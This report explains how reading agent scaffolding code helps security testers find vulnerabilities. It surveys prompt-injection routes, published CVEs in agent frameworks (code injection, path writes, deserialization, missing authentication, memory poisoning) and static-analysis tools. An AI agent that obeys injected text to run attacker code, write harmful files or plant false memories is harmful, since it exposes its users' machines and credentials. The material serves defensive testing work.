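# Using scaffolding source code to find vulnerabilities in language model agents

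## What surrounds the model in an agent, and what does access to its code mean?

A language model agent is a language model joined to ordinary software that lets it act. The model alone only turns text into more text. The software writes the model's input, reads its output, runs programs, edits files, fetches web pages and blocks some actions. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, defines an AI agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. Engineers also call this software a harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven agents that mostly write software, treats "scaffolding" and "harness" as near-synonyms.

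A red team is a group of people or programs that attacks a system, with its owner's consent or for research, to find its weaknesses. It can talk to an agent and watch what it does, and it can also read the scaffolding's source code to follow, line by line, what happens to a message. Nobody can read a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, in this way. Owners often withhold the code and reading it takes time, so testers need to know how much it adds to talking with the agent.

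Mini-SWE-Agent, a research baseline, has about 100 lines of code, while the code that Barbaste and colleagues examined has roughly four million. They found the same seven parts throughout, sometimes only in rudimentary form: the main loop, the connection to the model, the tools, memory, safety and permissions, the coordination of sub-agents, and the points where users can add extensions.

### One request, step by step

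In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) explains how the company's coding agent, Codex CLI, works. In one example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the text file that introduces the project to newcomers.

Before the model sees the request, fixed code in the scaffolding assembles a prompt. Codex puts in general instructions, a list of tools and the inputs each accepts, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it should ask permission, any standing instructions from the user's configuration files, the current folder, and finally the request. Each item has a role (system, developer, user or assistant) that indicates how much weight the model should give it. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a similar assembly in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine.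 In both, the prompt can also include memory from earlier sessions. The published code of Codex CLI doesn't reveal the whole prompt, because OpenAI's server supplies the system message and sets the order of the first items.

Next, the model either writes a final answer or requests a tool, in this case probably one that reads the existing README. The choice depends on the model's training and the prompt, and no line of the scaffolding code specifies it. Because the software usually samples the reply with some randomness, the same prompt may produce a different choice on another run.

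The model's reply is only text, or structured data that a program has yet to interpret. A parser, which is fixed code, searches the reply for the name of a tool and its inputs. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the usual arrangement with a calculator. The prompt specifies a format for the answer, the model returns the tool's name and the calculation to perform, and the parser extracts both.

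*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) divides the tool machinery into three pieces of code. A registry holds the tool definitions and supplies their descriptions to the model, a router uses the tool name in the model's call to find the function that handles it, and an executor runs that function and formats the result. OpenHands CLI has 4 tools in its registry by default, while Gemini CLI has 34. All five agents in the study also accept outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents, so the code in the repository does not always determine what an installed agent can do.

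Before the tool runs, a permission check may allow the action, block it or ask the user to decide. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) mentions policy rules, validation of the tool's inputs and human approval as forms of this control. A request to read a README would probably be allowed automatically, while a request to write to it might prompt the user for approval. Mini-SWE-Agent has few such controls beyond limits on cost and the number of steps. At the other end of the range described by Barbaste and colleagues, Codex combines written rules, a language model that reviews approval requests, and a sandbox, which is a walled-off environment that the operating system enforces. The check is therefore mostly fixed code, but a model can also contribute to the decision. According to Bolin, the Codex sandbox covers only the agent's own shell tool, and tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own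 guardrails, meaning the filters, rules or refusals that should stop harmful actions.

After the tool runs, the scaffolding appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The prompt now includes the README's text, so the model can request an edit. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another tool. One user request can take hundreds of rounds. If the prompt grows past a threshold, the scaffolding replaces the history with a shorter version. Fixed code sets the threshold, but in Codex the shorter version comes from OpenAI's server and part of it is encrypted.

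Not every agent divides the work like this. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examines the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and records who picks the next step. The model picks it in nine of them. In Agentless and AutoCodeRover, code fixes the sequence of phases and the model works within each phase. Prometheus mixes the two arrangements. In Aider, the user chooses the files and the model has no tools to call. Someone who reads the code should therefore be able to predict far more about Agentless than about an agent whose model picks every step.

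### What a conversation hides

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete a folder and the folder isn't deleted. The model may have declined. The prompt may have told it never to delete anything, or the parser may have failed to recognise a badly formatted tool call. The registry may have no tool for deleting, or the permission check may have blocked the action. These causes can look alike from the chat window, especially because the model usually writes the closing message and can be wrong about what happened.

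When an attempt fails, a tester needs to know whether a rule in the code blocked it or the model refused. A simple rule in code gives the same result on the same input until somebody edits it, whereas a model refuses with some probability. If a model complies with one attempt in a hundred, and the attempts are independent, there is about a 37% chance (0.99^100) that a hundred attempts in a row will all fail. A tester who sees a hundred failures therefore can't tell from that record alone whether the cause was a firm rule or the model.

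Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor who can only send queries to an AI system cannot study its input and output filters separately from the rest. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that guardrails in a released product can hide what the model is capable of. An outside tester may therefore underrate the model. Rombaut finds that it is also hard to separate the model from its scaffolding in research on how coding agents behave. If agents with shorter runs succeed more often, the cause could be scaffolding that stops early, scaffolding that searches well, or a small budget of steps.

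Some faults belong to no single component, so an agent can be unsafe even when each part is correct. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* that a model's refusal does not help if the parser strips it out, and that a sandbox does not help if the router finds the tool outside it. In the local agents they study, such as OpenClaw, every stage of the scaffolding runs with the full privileges of the user who started the program, so no internal boundary limits the damage from a mistake in any one stage.

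Developers who control the program can separate the model's influence from that of the surrounding code. The method in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) replaces the model with a stand-in that returns prepared replies, records a trace of each step, and automatically checks whether the agent did what it should. Because the replies are fixed, a failure points to the code. The paper supports the method with case studies but does not compare development with and without it on a large scale, so it is unknown how many extra faults the method catches.

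### Two meanings of white-box

Software testers have long classified their methods by how much the tester can see of a program's internals. NIST's glossary entry for *black box testing* describes tests that examine what an application does without looking at its internal workings. Its entry for *White Box Testing* describes a method that requires explicit and substantial knowledge of the internal structure and implementation. In grey-box testing, which falls between them, the tester has some internal information while the program runs. For agents, *VeriGrey* (2026) uses the sequence of tools the agent calls as that information.

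People who audit models use the term "white-box access" differently. For Casper and colleagues, it means access to the model's weights, its activations (the intermediate values it computes) and its gradients (which show how small changes would alter the output), along with the ability to train it further. They class source code as "outside-the-box" access, together with documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes the same distinction.

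| Access | When auditing a model | When testing an agent's scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Queries and outputs | Messages to the agent, its replies and the visible effects of its actions |
| Grey-box | Some internals, such as the probabilities of possible outputs | Some internal information, such as a record of the tools called |
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients, further training | The scaffolding's source code |

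*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) groups source code with weights and training procedure under white-box access. The labels are loose even within software testing. Liu and colleagues' testing tool, AgentFuzz, counts as grey-box although it uses the agent's code to choose its targets.

An agent's scaffolding code can be public when its model's weights are not, and the reverse. Anyone can read the source of Codex CLI, but the proprietary OpenAI models it uses by default are available only through an interface. The assistant tested in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) was proprietary but ran on open models, and the paper describes the testers' access to its application code as white-box. A tester with the weights can calculate inputs that push the model towards a particular output, but the weights don't show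 whether the permission check runs before or after the tool. The scaffolding's code does show this, but not which tool calls the model will make. In this report, white-box testing of an agent means testing with the scaffolding's source code, unless the sentence mentions weights.

### The vocabulary of flaws

In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in what the model reads so that the model follows the attacker instead of the user. In the example above, the README could contain a passage telling the agent to drop the diagram and do something else. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace the attack to the way an application joins untrusted input to a prompt from a more trusted party. Roles such as "developer" and "user" indicate what the model should favour, but they do not force it to comply.

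Other terms come from older work on software security. A source is a point where untrusted data enters a program, such as the chat box or a downloaded file. A sink is a sensitive operation that the data may reach, such as the function that runs shell commands. A program has a taint-style vulnerability when untrusted data can get from a source to a sink without adequate checking. For example, a calculator tool has this vulnerability if it runs any text it receives as code instead of accepting only numbers and arithmetic signs. Anyone who can steer the model's reply can then run code on the machine that hosts the tool, which is called remote code execution if they do it from elsewhere. Liu and colleagues blame developers who rely too heavily on the model's output and pass it on without cleaning it.

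A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Liu and colleagues found 34 flaws in open-source agents, and these had received 23 CVE numbers by publication.

Zhang and colleagues wrote rules for scanning agent code and tested one set on 217 published OpenClaw flaws that they had not used to write the rules. That set caught about 145 of them, so its recall, the share of real flaws it reported, was 66.8%. Precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, was low when they scanned live code, and people had to sort the real flaws from the false alarms by hand.

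### Why testing with the code is fair

A system should stay secure even if attackers know how it works. This principle is the standard reply to developers who might object that a tester with the source code has an advantage that real attackers lack. Auguste Kerckhoffs set it out in 1883 in two articles on military ciphers, and the mathematician Claude Shannon later summarized it as "the enemy knows the system." Kerckhoffs required that a cipher system cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands, so only the key has to stay secret.

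In an agent, passwords and access tokens are the key. The prompts, parser, router and permission rules make up the system, and by Kerckhoffs's standard they should stay secure even if an attacker has read them. Many agents' source code is already public, including that of all 13 in Rombaut's study. Unpublished code may also become available. Rombaut left out Claude Code because Anthropic had not published its source, but Barbaste and colleagues analysed it the same year from a circulating snapshot.

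The analogy with ciphers is imperfect. A good cipher gives an attacker without the key almost nothing to work with, but a model may sometimes misbehave even when the code around it works well. Secrecy can also delay attackers, and Vassilev and colleagues call attacks with little or no inside knowledge the most practical kind. They still justify white-box tests on the grounds that these measure a system against the worst-case attacker and help to evaluate possible defences. Whether an attacker knows the code affects how soon a flaw needs fixing, but the flaw exists either way. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should build as if their code were already public, though they need not publish it. A white-box test checks whether a system was built this way.

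## Which reported vulnerabilities lie in the code around the model?

Most reported vulnerabilities in agent software are of types that existed long before language models. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) covers 295 GitHub security advisories that mention language-model software, published between January 2025 and January 2026. An advisory is a public notice that describes a flaw and usually gives the version that fixes it. The most common labels were code injection (24 advisories), command injection (22) and unsafe loading of stored data (22). The researchers found no type of coding error specific to language models.

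In *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, Shen, Dai and colleagues studied 221 flaws in 50 popular open-source agent applications. Of these, 95 were in the user interface, 68 in the tools, and 29 in the code that displays results. Only three were in the component that connects to the model, and even those came from how the code loaded the model's settings or handled its output. The most common cause, with 52 cases, was code that passed the model's output to a tool without adequately checking it.

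### Model output that reaches a sensitive operation

Microsoft (2026) described two such flaws in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework for building agents. The company's researchers demonstrated the first with an agent that finds hotels. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model called a search tool with the city's name. The framework inserted that name into a line of Python code and ran the line to filter its records. An attacker who could influence the name through prompt injection could therefore run their own code on the machine hosting the agent.

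The framework's developers had foreseen this danger, so their code rejected a list of forbidden names and ran the filter in a restricted environment, but the researchers got past both defences. The fix relies mainly on a list of allowed constructs, such as comparisons and arithmetic, and rejects others. The flaw affected only agents that used the framework's in-memory store with the default search settings. MITRE's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026), the public record of the flaw, lists avoiding that store in production as a workaround.

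A city name should only be treated as data, so the developers could fix this flaw without losing a feature. That is harder when the tool's purpose is to run the model's code. PALChain, a module of the LangChain framework, solves arithmetic and logic problems by running Python that the model writes. Shen and colleagues describe how LangChain's developers blocked some operations after a 2023 report, but researchers found ways around the block more than once. The developers eventually accepted that filtering could not guarantee safety and moved PALChain into a separate package for experimental code.

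Database tools have the same problem. LlamaIndex, a framework that connects models to data, has a module that uses a model to turn a user's question into a database query, then runs it. A user could get the model to write a query that deletes a table (CVE-2024-23751). LlamaIndex's developers replied that a tool of this kind will always be exploitable and that people who build on it must use it safely.

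The second Semantic Kernel flaw concerned file paths. The framework can run an agent's Python code in a cloud sandbox, and helper functions copy files between the sandbox and the host, the computer running the agent. In the .NET version, the developers had accidentally marked the download function as a tool that the model could call. The model could then set the path where a file was saved on the host, and no code checked that path. An attacker could use a prompt injection to save a harmful file where the host would later run it.

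Microsoft removed the function from the model's tools and added a check that the path is in a permitted folder. Before the fix, the function had no folder restriction, whereas a typical path flaw lets an attacker get around an existing one. Averlon's *CVE-2026-25592*, a copy of the public record, gives the flaw a severity score of 10, the maximum on the standard scale (CVSS).

### Internal addresses and saved state

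Many programs accept requests from their own machine or internal network that they would refuse from the internet. In a server-side request forgery, an attacker gets a program on that machine or network to send a request for them. Shen and colleagues give an example from LangChain, where one loader reads a website's sitemap (a list of its pages) and copies each page into the agent's knowledge base. If an attacker put an internal address in the sitemap, the loader could fetch a private page, and users could later retrieve its contents by asking the agent questions.

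AutoGen Studio, a Microsoft interface for trying out agents on a developer's own computer, had a related flaw. Its control channel, which starts MCP tool servers, accepted connections only from pages on the same machine. This check stops a malicious website in an ordinary browser. But Microsoft (2026) explained in a June post that an agent with a web browser also runs on that machine, so a script on a page the agent opens could pass the check.

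Two other errors made this serious. The login check skipped the control channel because the developers expected the channel to do its own check, which it didn't. The channel also started any program that a request named. An attacker could therefore run a program under the developer's account just by getting the agent to open a malicious page.

The maintainers made the channel require the normal login check and stopped it from taking the program's name from the incoming connection. Microsoft found the flaw before any packaged release contained it, so it affected only people who built AutoGen Studio from the development code during a limited period.

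Agents that work on long tasks save their progress in checkpoints. To load one, the program turns stored data back into working objects, which is called deserialization. With some formats, the stored data can make the program run code during this step. LangGraph, a framework for long-running agents, had this flaw in its default loader. According to the advisory reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-64439*, an attacker who could get an application to save crafted data in one format might run code when the application loaded it. The fixed version no longer rebuilds custom objects from that format.

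The danger depends on who can write to the store. To exploit a later LangGraph flaw, CVE-2026-28277, an attacker must already be able to alter the saved data, for instance after breaking into the database. The advisory reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026) therefore classes it as a "post-exploitation / defense-in-depth issue". OSV's *CVE-2026-48775* describes a third LangGraph flaw in similar terms. These flaws can make an existing break-in worse, but they don't let an outsider in.

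The security company Check Point reported a more exposed case in Microsoft Agent Framework. *Check Point Finds 11 Flaws Across Every Major Agent Framework* (Callahan, 2026) reports that one user could use prompt injection to plant harmful data in a checkpoint, and that the data would run as code when another user rewound their session. Microsoft patched the flaw and paid a $10,000 reward, but nobody issued a CVE.

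The release notes for an April version, *github microsoft/agent-framework python-1.0.1* (2026), describe a new default that loads only approved object types from checkpoints. This would address the problem Callahan describes, although the notes do not mention Check Point. On 17 November, someone uploaded two unauthorised versions of the package that stole credentials. On 25 November, Microsoft (2026) announced that the framework's official repository was temporarily offline as a precaution.

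### Missing authentication and altered memory

Ruflo is software that coordinates the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Its default installation let anyone who could reach it over the network send tool calls without logging in. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-59726 Detail* (2026), an outsider could use these calls to run commands in Ruflo's container (an isolated environment for the program), read the API keys used for model access, and insert false entries into the memory the agents learn from.

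According to Forkast, Ruflo's maintainer merged a fix within hours of the report on 30 June 2026. The update does not remove false entries that an attacker has already added, so operators have to inspect the memory themselves. They also have to replace their keys. In MITRE's *CVE-2026-59726* (2026), CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed no known exploitation as of 9 July.

A login doesn't help much if the program doesn't check what each user may do. Paperclip is an open-source platform for running groups of agents as a company without human staff. *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands* (Mascellino, 2026) describes three flaws that the security firm Oasis found in Paperclip. The most severe let anyone register, approve their own request for a powerful access key, and use the key to import a company. Paperclip allowed only administrators to create a company directly,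 but the import function had a weaker check. An imported company could contain an agent whose settings made the server run a program of the attacker's choice. The fix requires administrator rights to import a new company.

Another Paperclip flaw affected its local mode, which treated every request as coming from an administrator. A malicious web page could make a developer's browser send requests that Paperclip accepted as local. Paperclip's developers had assumed that anything reaching the program from the same machine was trustworthy, much as AutoGen Studio's developers had. Paperclip now checks the host name in each request.

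Memory can also be the main target. The tool server mcp-memory-service stores notes that agents can look up later. According to an advisory reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2026-49291* (2026), the server's MCP endpoint required only read permission, even for requests that write or delete, while its ordinary web interface required write permission. A client with read-only access could therefore add false memories or erase real ones. Because the scaffolding may put memories into later prompts, a false one can affect sessions the attacker takes no part in. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-51006 · Doobidoo · Mcp-Memory-Service* (2026) lists a severity of 8.1 and a patched version.

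### Which attacks need the model?

These cases differ in how much an attacker needs the model to do.

| Case | What the model has to do | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Kernel search filter | Pass on the attacker's text as a search value | Python version 1.39.4 |
| Semantic Kernel file download | Call the tool with a path the attacker wants | .NET version 1.71.0 |
| AutoGen Studio control channel | Open a web page | Development code, before release |
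| LangGraph saved state (CVE-2025-64439) | Possibly nothing, if the attacker can get data saved another way | langgraph-checkpoint 3.0 |
| Paperclip company import | Nothing | 2026.416.0 |
| Ruflo tool calls | Nothing | 3.16.3 |
| mcp-memory-service | Nothing | 10.65.3 |

In the Semantic Kernel cases, the harmful value passes through the model, so a tester could trigger either flaw by talking to the agent. But the model might refuse or clean up the value before calling the tool. The tester would then see only a failed attempt and could miss the flaw. Someone who reads the code can see that the operation will accept a harmful value if it receives one.

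In the Ruflo, Paperclip and memory-service cases, the attacker's request goes straight to the program and never reaches the model, so these flaws would be just as dangerous even if the model refused every harmful request. Questioning the model cannot reveal them, because a chat message takes the normal route through the user's own login. The model's answers also draw only on its training data and its prompt, and a prompt does not usually list the program's network addresses or the checks on each one.

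This limit applies to questioning the model, but black-box testing can include more than that. A tester without the code could send requests directly to Ruflo's server and notice that it requires no login. However, the tester would have trouble knowing which addresses to try and what level of access to use. The code lists these, and a reader can compare the check on Paperclip's import function with the one on its creation function.

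Shen and colleagues' counts show roughly how common each kind is. They classify 82 of the 221 flaws they studied (37%) as agent-specific, meaning that an attack has to involve the prompts, the model or the retrieved knowledge. This category is broader than flaws in which the attack passes through the model, since it includes the LangChain sitemap flaw, where the damage begins while the program is still collecting documents. They attribute 63 flaws (29%) to root causes described in terms of the model's output. By either count, most of the flaws do not depend on what the model writes.

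### What the counts measure

In *ToFu* (October 2026), Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues tested 273 open-source MCP servers and verified 253 vulnerabilities, which affected 343 tools on 118 of the servers. The tools outnumber the vulnerabilities because several tools can share one faulty piece of code.

Their program, ToFu, starts from the description that each tool gives the model. If the description limits paths to a workspace, for example, ToFu tries paths outside it. It has 74 such checks. A language model selects the relevant ones and suggests starting inputs, and ToFu then runs each tool on many variations, usually for 60 seconds. It reports a problem when it observes a dangerous operation or when a tool accepts an input that its description rules out. The researchers reproduced the 508 initial reports and read the servers' code. They rejected 103 reports as harmless and removed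 152 duplicates.

Most of the 253 vulnerabilities would not let an attacker take over a machine. In 115, the tool returned hostile text without making it safe to display, and in 58 an attacker could insert text into the program's logs (together, 68% of the total). Another 64 involved file paths, seven involved requests to internal addresses, five leaked data, three allowed command injection, and one left a temporary file behind.

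Ananto and colleagues found vulnerabilities in 118 of 273 MCP servers (43%), but that rate can't be assumed to hold for all MCP servers. They began with 1,404 repositories that offered at least one tool. They could install and query 482 of them, and 273 could complete a call without an error such as a missing password or outside service. This often excluded servers that connect to private accounts, where a flaw might do more harm. The 273 servers contained 3,405 tools, but only about 1,500 ran in the researchers' repeat experiments, so the share of faulty tools is also uncertain.

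ToFu also gives its inputs directly to the tools, so a verified vulnerability means that the tool mishandles a hostile value. An attacker would still have to get a model to send one. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) set a stricter standard, counting a flaw only after an agent had carried an attack through to the sensitive operation. It scanned 39,884 repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws.

VIPER-MCP looks for three classes of vulnerability: command injection, requests to internal addresses, and file paths. ToFu found 74 flaws in those classes, or about 27 per 100 servers, compared with about 0.27 per 100 repositories for VIPER-MCP. This hundredfold gap is probably due more to the methods than to the servers. ToFu's rate covers only servers that ran successfully, and it includes flaws whether or not a model cooperates.

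*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) counts vulnerabilities that people had already reported. It searched CVE entries and the advisories and issue pages of 100 MCP repositories ranked by popularity on GitHub, and found 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers. The count covers known flaws in well-known projects, so it can't show how often a typical server has a vulnerability.

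### What the public record leaves out

All of these surveys rely on open-source software, which outsiders can read, install and test without permission. A proprietary agent may have the same flaws but no public entries. Popular projects also attract more scrutiny. Shen and colleagues chose their 50 applications by number of GitHub stars, and Check Point's 11 findings all came from six well-known frameworks its researchers chose to examine. A high number of advisories could mean that a framework's code is weak, that skilled people examined it, or that its maintainers report problems openly.

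Some confirmed flaws never receive a CVE. In addition to the checkpoint flaw in Microsoft Agent Framework, Callahan reports one in Google's Agent Development Kit that let outsiders run code through a development feature that required no login. Google at first declined to treat this as a bug, then issued a partial fix but no CVE. LlamaIndex's security policy generally excludes database flaws of the kind described above. Developers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, so Shen and colleagues searched GitHub discussions as well as the official databases.

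The entries that do exist can be hard to use. GitHub's advisories have no field for whether a language model is involved, so Shifat and colleagues had to search by keyword. Of their 295 advisories, 35 concerned packages whose main function was unrelated to language models, and the search would have missed any advisory that lacked the keywords. Records of the same flaw can also conflict. MITRE's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026) states that no patch for a LangGraph flaw is public, but the GitHub advisory reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-g48c-2wqr-h844* (2026) lists a fix in version 1.0.10.

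A recorded fix does not always work, either. Developers had tried to fix 159 of the 221 flaws that Shen and colleagues studied, but attackers could still exploit 43 of those 159. In 24 of the 43, the model's output reached a tool without adequate checking, as it did in PALChain.

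## What can static analysis find, and how often is it wrong?

Static analysis searches a program's code for flaws, including taint-style vulnerabilities, without running it. A static analyser can check thousands of files in an hour, and it needs no working installation, passwords or language model. But it has to predict what the program might do, so it reports some flaws that don't exist and misses some real ones.

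### Following a value through the code

Suppose an online shop has a support agent with a tool called `look_up_orders`. The tool takes a customer's name, inserts it into the text of a database query, and passes the query to a helper function, `run_query`, which sends it to the database. If the name contains query code, it can change what the query does, so the tool might return other customers' orders.

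An analyser first parses the code into a tree of grammatical parts. From the tree it builds a call graph, which has an arrow from each function to every function it calls. In the shop's program, one arrow leads from `look_up_orders` to `run_query` and another from `run_query` to the database library. These arrows show that the tool can lead to a database query, but not that the customer's name ends up in the query. To establish that, the analyser needs data-flow analysis, which tracks a value through every assignment, every text that includes it and every function that receives it.

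The analyser also needs a list of sources and sinks. Here the source is the name that the tool receives, and the sink is the library function that runs queries. The analyser marks the name as tainted, along with everything the program computes from it, and looks for a path to the sink. It also needs a list of sanitisers, which are operations that make a value safe for a particular sink. *VIPER-MCP* uses this method on MCP servers. It treats the inputs of each tool as sources and raises an alert only if it finds a path without a suitable sanitiser. In the shop example, the name goes into the query text, then to `run_query`, then to the database, without being sanitised.

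The usual repair is a parameterised query, which keeps the query's text fixed, with a placeholder for the name, and sends the name to the database separately. The database then treats the name as data, whatever it contains. If the analyser's list of sanitisers includes parameterised queries, the alert disappears after the repair. Otherwise it remains as a false positive.

Analysers differ in how much of this work they do. Semgrep, a widely used scanner, mostly compares code with templates, such as one for a query built from pieces of text. CodeQL does more. As *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) describes, it turns a repository into a database and runs security queries against it, and some of its alerts include the route the data took.

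Finding a sink is not enough to establish that a tool is vulnerable. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) gives an example of three agent tools that all run a system command. The first passes the agent's input straight to the command. The second overwrites the input with a fixed value, so the input can't affect the command. The third accepts the input only if it is on a list of allowed values. A search for the command would flag all three, although only the first passes the input on unchecked.

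Cui's analyser found 23,866 sensitive operations in 67 agent repositories, and evidence that outside or agent-facing input might influence 41% of them. Cui then reproduced 22 behaviours under controlled conditions. One was a confirmed vulnerability and another awaited disclosure. The other 20 were real sensitive behaviours, but protections or limits on their use meant they didn't count as vulnerabilities. An analyser's findings therefore still need a lot of checking. Cui picked the 22 cases deliberately, so one in 22 isn't an estimate of how often sensitive operations are vulnerabilities.

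### Links that the code does not contain

The shop's code never calls `look_up_orders`, so the function has no caller in the code's call graph. The developer registers it as a tool, often by putting a short label above it, and the framework calls it when the model's reply contains the function's name. An analyser that starts from known entry points won't reach the function or mark the customer's name as a source.

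Web frameworks posed a similar problem, and analysers now include models of how the popular ones connect a web address to a function. According to *Unsafe by Flow* (2026), these models work well for frameworks such as Flask but often miss the tools in MCP servers, because developers register them in many different styles. Standard lists of sources and sinks also don't suit these servers well. The analysis in *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) similarly can't follow data through LangChain's tool calls, because it can't determine which tool the framework will call.

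Modeling the framework more accurately can restore the link between a registered tool and its function, but it can't predict which tool the language model will choose. *AgentRaft* (2026) contrasts traditional call graphs, which describe fixed routes, with agents, in which the model decides how to move from one tool to the next. Static analyses usually handle this by including every move that the code permits, which covers more of the dangerous routes but also includes some that no model would ever take.

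LLMSmith was an early attempt to deal with these gaps. *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) used it to look for remote code execution in 11 frameworks. LLMSmith works backwards from functions that execute code. It finds the files that mention those functions and builds a call graph of those files alone. It then looks for callers of the functions it has just found, and repeats the process until it reaches a function that the framework offers to app developers. This avoids analysing the whole framework. PyCG, a general tool for building Python call graphs, exceeded a one-hour limit on four of the 11 frameworks and found 13 call chains in the rest. LLMSmith found 51 chains across all 11 in under a minute.

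One call chain in LangChain starts at a function that creates an agent for answering questions about spreadsheet files. The agent uses a general-purpose loop, which can call a tool that runs Python. The loop's code doesn't name that tool, so an ordinary call graph doesn't connect the two. LLMSmith finds the connection by looking for places where the program creates an object of the tool's class or a related class. This worked for six of the eight implicit calls in the 11 frameworks.

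LLMSmith does no data-flow analysis, which the researchers considered too slow for code of this size. There were only 51 chains, so they could check by hand whether an attacker could control the code at the end of each one. They got 44 to execute code of their choice, and the other seven (13.7%) were false positives. In one of the seven, LLMSmith had treated two functions with the same name as one. In the others, either an outsider had no control over the code that ran or the framework contained the damage, as Auto-GPT did by running the code in a separate container.

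The search led to 20 vulnerabilities, including the one in PALChain, and developers confirmed 17 of them. Other researchers had already reported one. Nineteen allowed remote code execution, as expected, because the search started at functions that execute code. LLMSmith didn't search for missing logins or leaked passwords. It is unclear how many dangerous chains it missed, because nobody has a full list of those in the 11 frameworks.

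*AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) puts the missing links into a separate graph, called an agent dependency graph. Its nodes are agents, prompts, models, tools, stored memory and control policies such as approval steps. The graph records which nodes belong together, which agents can pass control to which tools or other agents, and where information can travel.

In the paper's example, a research agent can search the web and hand a task to an operations agent, which can send email only with approval. Both agents share a memory. In the Python code, these relations appear as entries in lists and settings. AgentFlow recognises 143 such constructs from five frameworks and converts them into arrows in a graph. One path leads from the research agent to the operations agent, then through the approval step to the email tool. Other arrows show how information the research agent found on a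 web page could reach an email through the shared memory. The graph doesn't show whether any of this will happen on a given run.

To find risks, AgentFlow searches the graph for cases where a prompt can influence an agent, the agent can call a sensitive tool, and information from the agent can enter the tool's inputs. Wang and colleagues ran this search on 5,399 Python projects from GitHub and got 4,357 findings in 238 of them (4.4%).

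Two of the researchers then read the code behind 100 findings and judged 73 to be real. In 25 of the 27 errors, the path in the graph existed, but AgentFlow treated the tool at its end as more dangerous than it was. The tool might only read local files, run read-only database queries or do restricted arithmetic. The researchers also read the code of 100 agents that had powerful tools but no findings, and found nine missed risks. Most involved tools that the program attaches while it runs, or developers' own wrappers around commands.

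A real finding here means that a prompt can influence what a powerful tool does, which may be what the developer intended. The most common effect, found in 129 of the 238 projects, was sending data to the outside, and any agent that writes and sends email will have such a path. AgentFlow's definition also includes paths that pass through an approval step. The findings therefore show where an agent needs protection, but a person still has to check whether the existing protection is adequate.

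Wang and colleagues also compared AgentFlow's graphs with those of two existing tools on 60 projects. AgentFlow recovered a median of 28 links per project, while Agentic Radar recovered two and Agent-Wiz none. The comparison doesn't report what share of the links are correct, and a tool that includes every permitted move will tend to have more links.

### Rules written for agents

A simpler approach is to scan for known bad patterns, including some typical of agents. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a tool that runs four scanners side by side. One examines Python code, one looks for passwords and access keys, one reads the configuration files that connect an agent to MCP servers, and one looks for excessive privileges, such as a background program that runs with administrator rights. General code scanners don't interpret these configuration files, but Agent Audit can,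 for instance, flag a setting that gives a tool server access to far more folders than it needs.

Agent Audit's Python scanner gives each finding a confidence score. In the shop example, it would not trace the customer's name from `look_up_orders` into `run_query`, because it follows data only within a single function. But it treats every function's inputs as possible sources, so it would still flag `run_query` for passing an unknown query to the database. Because `run_query` is an ordinary function, the score would start at 0.55, which counts as information only. The same code inside a tool function would start at 0.90, which counts as a warning. A sanitiser multiplies the score by 0.20, so after the repair the finding in `run_query` would drop to 0.11. Agent Audit would then hide it, as it does any finding under 0.30.

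These scores depend on what counts as a sanitiser. Agent Audit's list includes type checks, which can confirm that a name is text but don't detect hostile text. Counting them as sanitisers could therefore hide a real flaw. The developers set the thresholds by trial rather than deriving them from a formal model.

The Agent Audit paper reports a test on its own benchmark of 22 samples, in which experts had marked 42 vulnerabilities. Agent Audit found 40 and raised six false alarms, so its recall was 95.2% and its precision 87.0%. Semgrep found 10 and Bandit, a scanner for Python, found 11, both without false alarms. The paper gives Bandit's recall as 29.7%, but the counts behind that figure add up to only 37 vulnerabilities. Out of all 42, Bandit's recall would be 26.2%.

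The choice of vulnerabilities explains much of the difference. Ten of the 42 were in MCP configurations, where Semgrep found none, and 12 were exposed credentials, of which Semgrep found one. If those groups don't overlap, they account for about two-thirds of Agent Audit's 30-flaw lead over Semgrep. Reading configuration files is useful, but such a lead mainly shows that Agent Audit checks more places.

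ClawAudit, the rule set that Zhang and colleagues wrote for OpenClaw, was tested on a much larger scale. Its 47 Semgrep rules and 30 CodeQL queries cover prompts, tools, isolation, network traffic and access control. A typical query looks for code that builds a file path from a variable whose name suggests outside input, such as "filename" or "request". It raises an alert if the surrounding function doesn't check that the path stays in a permitted folder.

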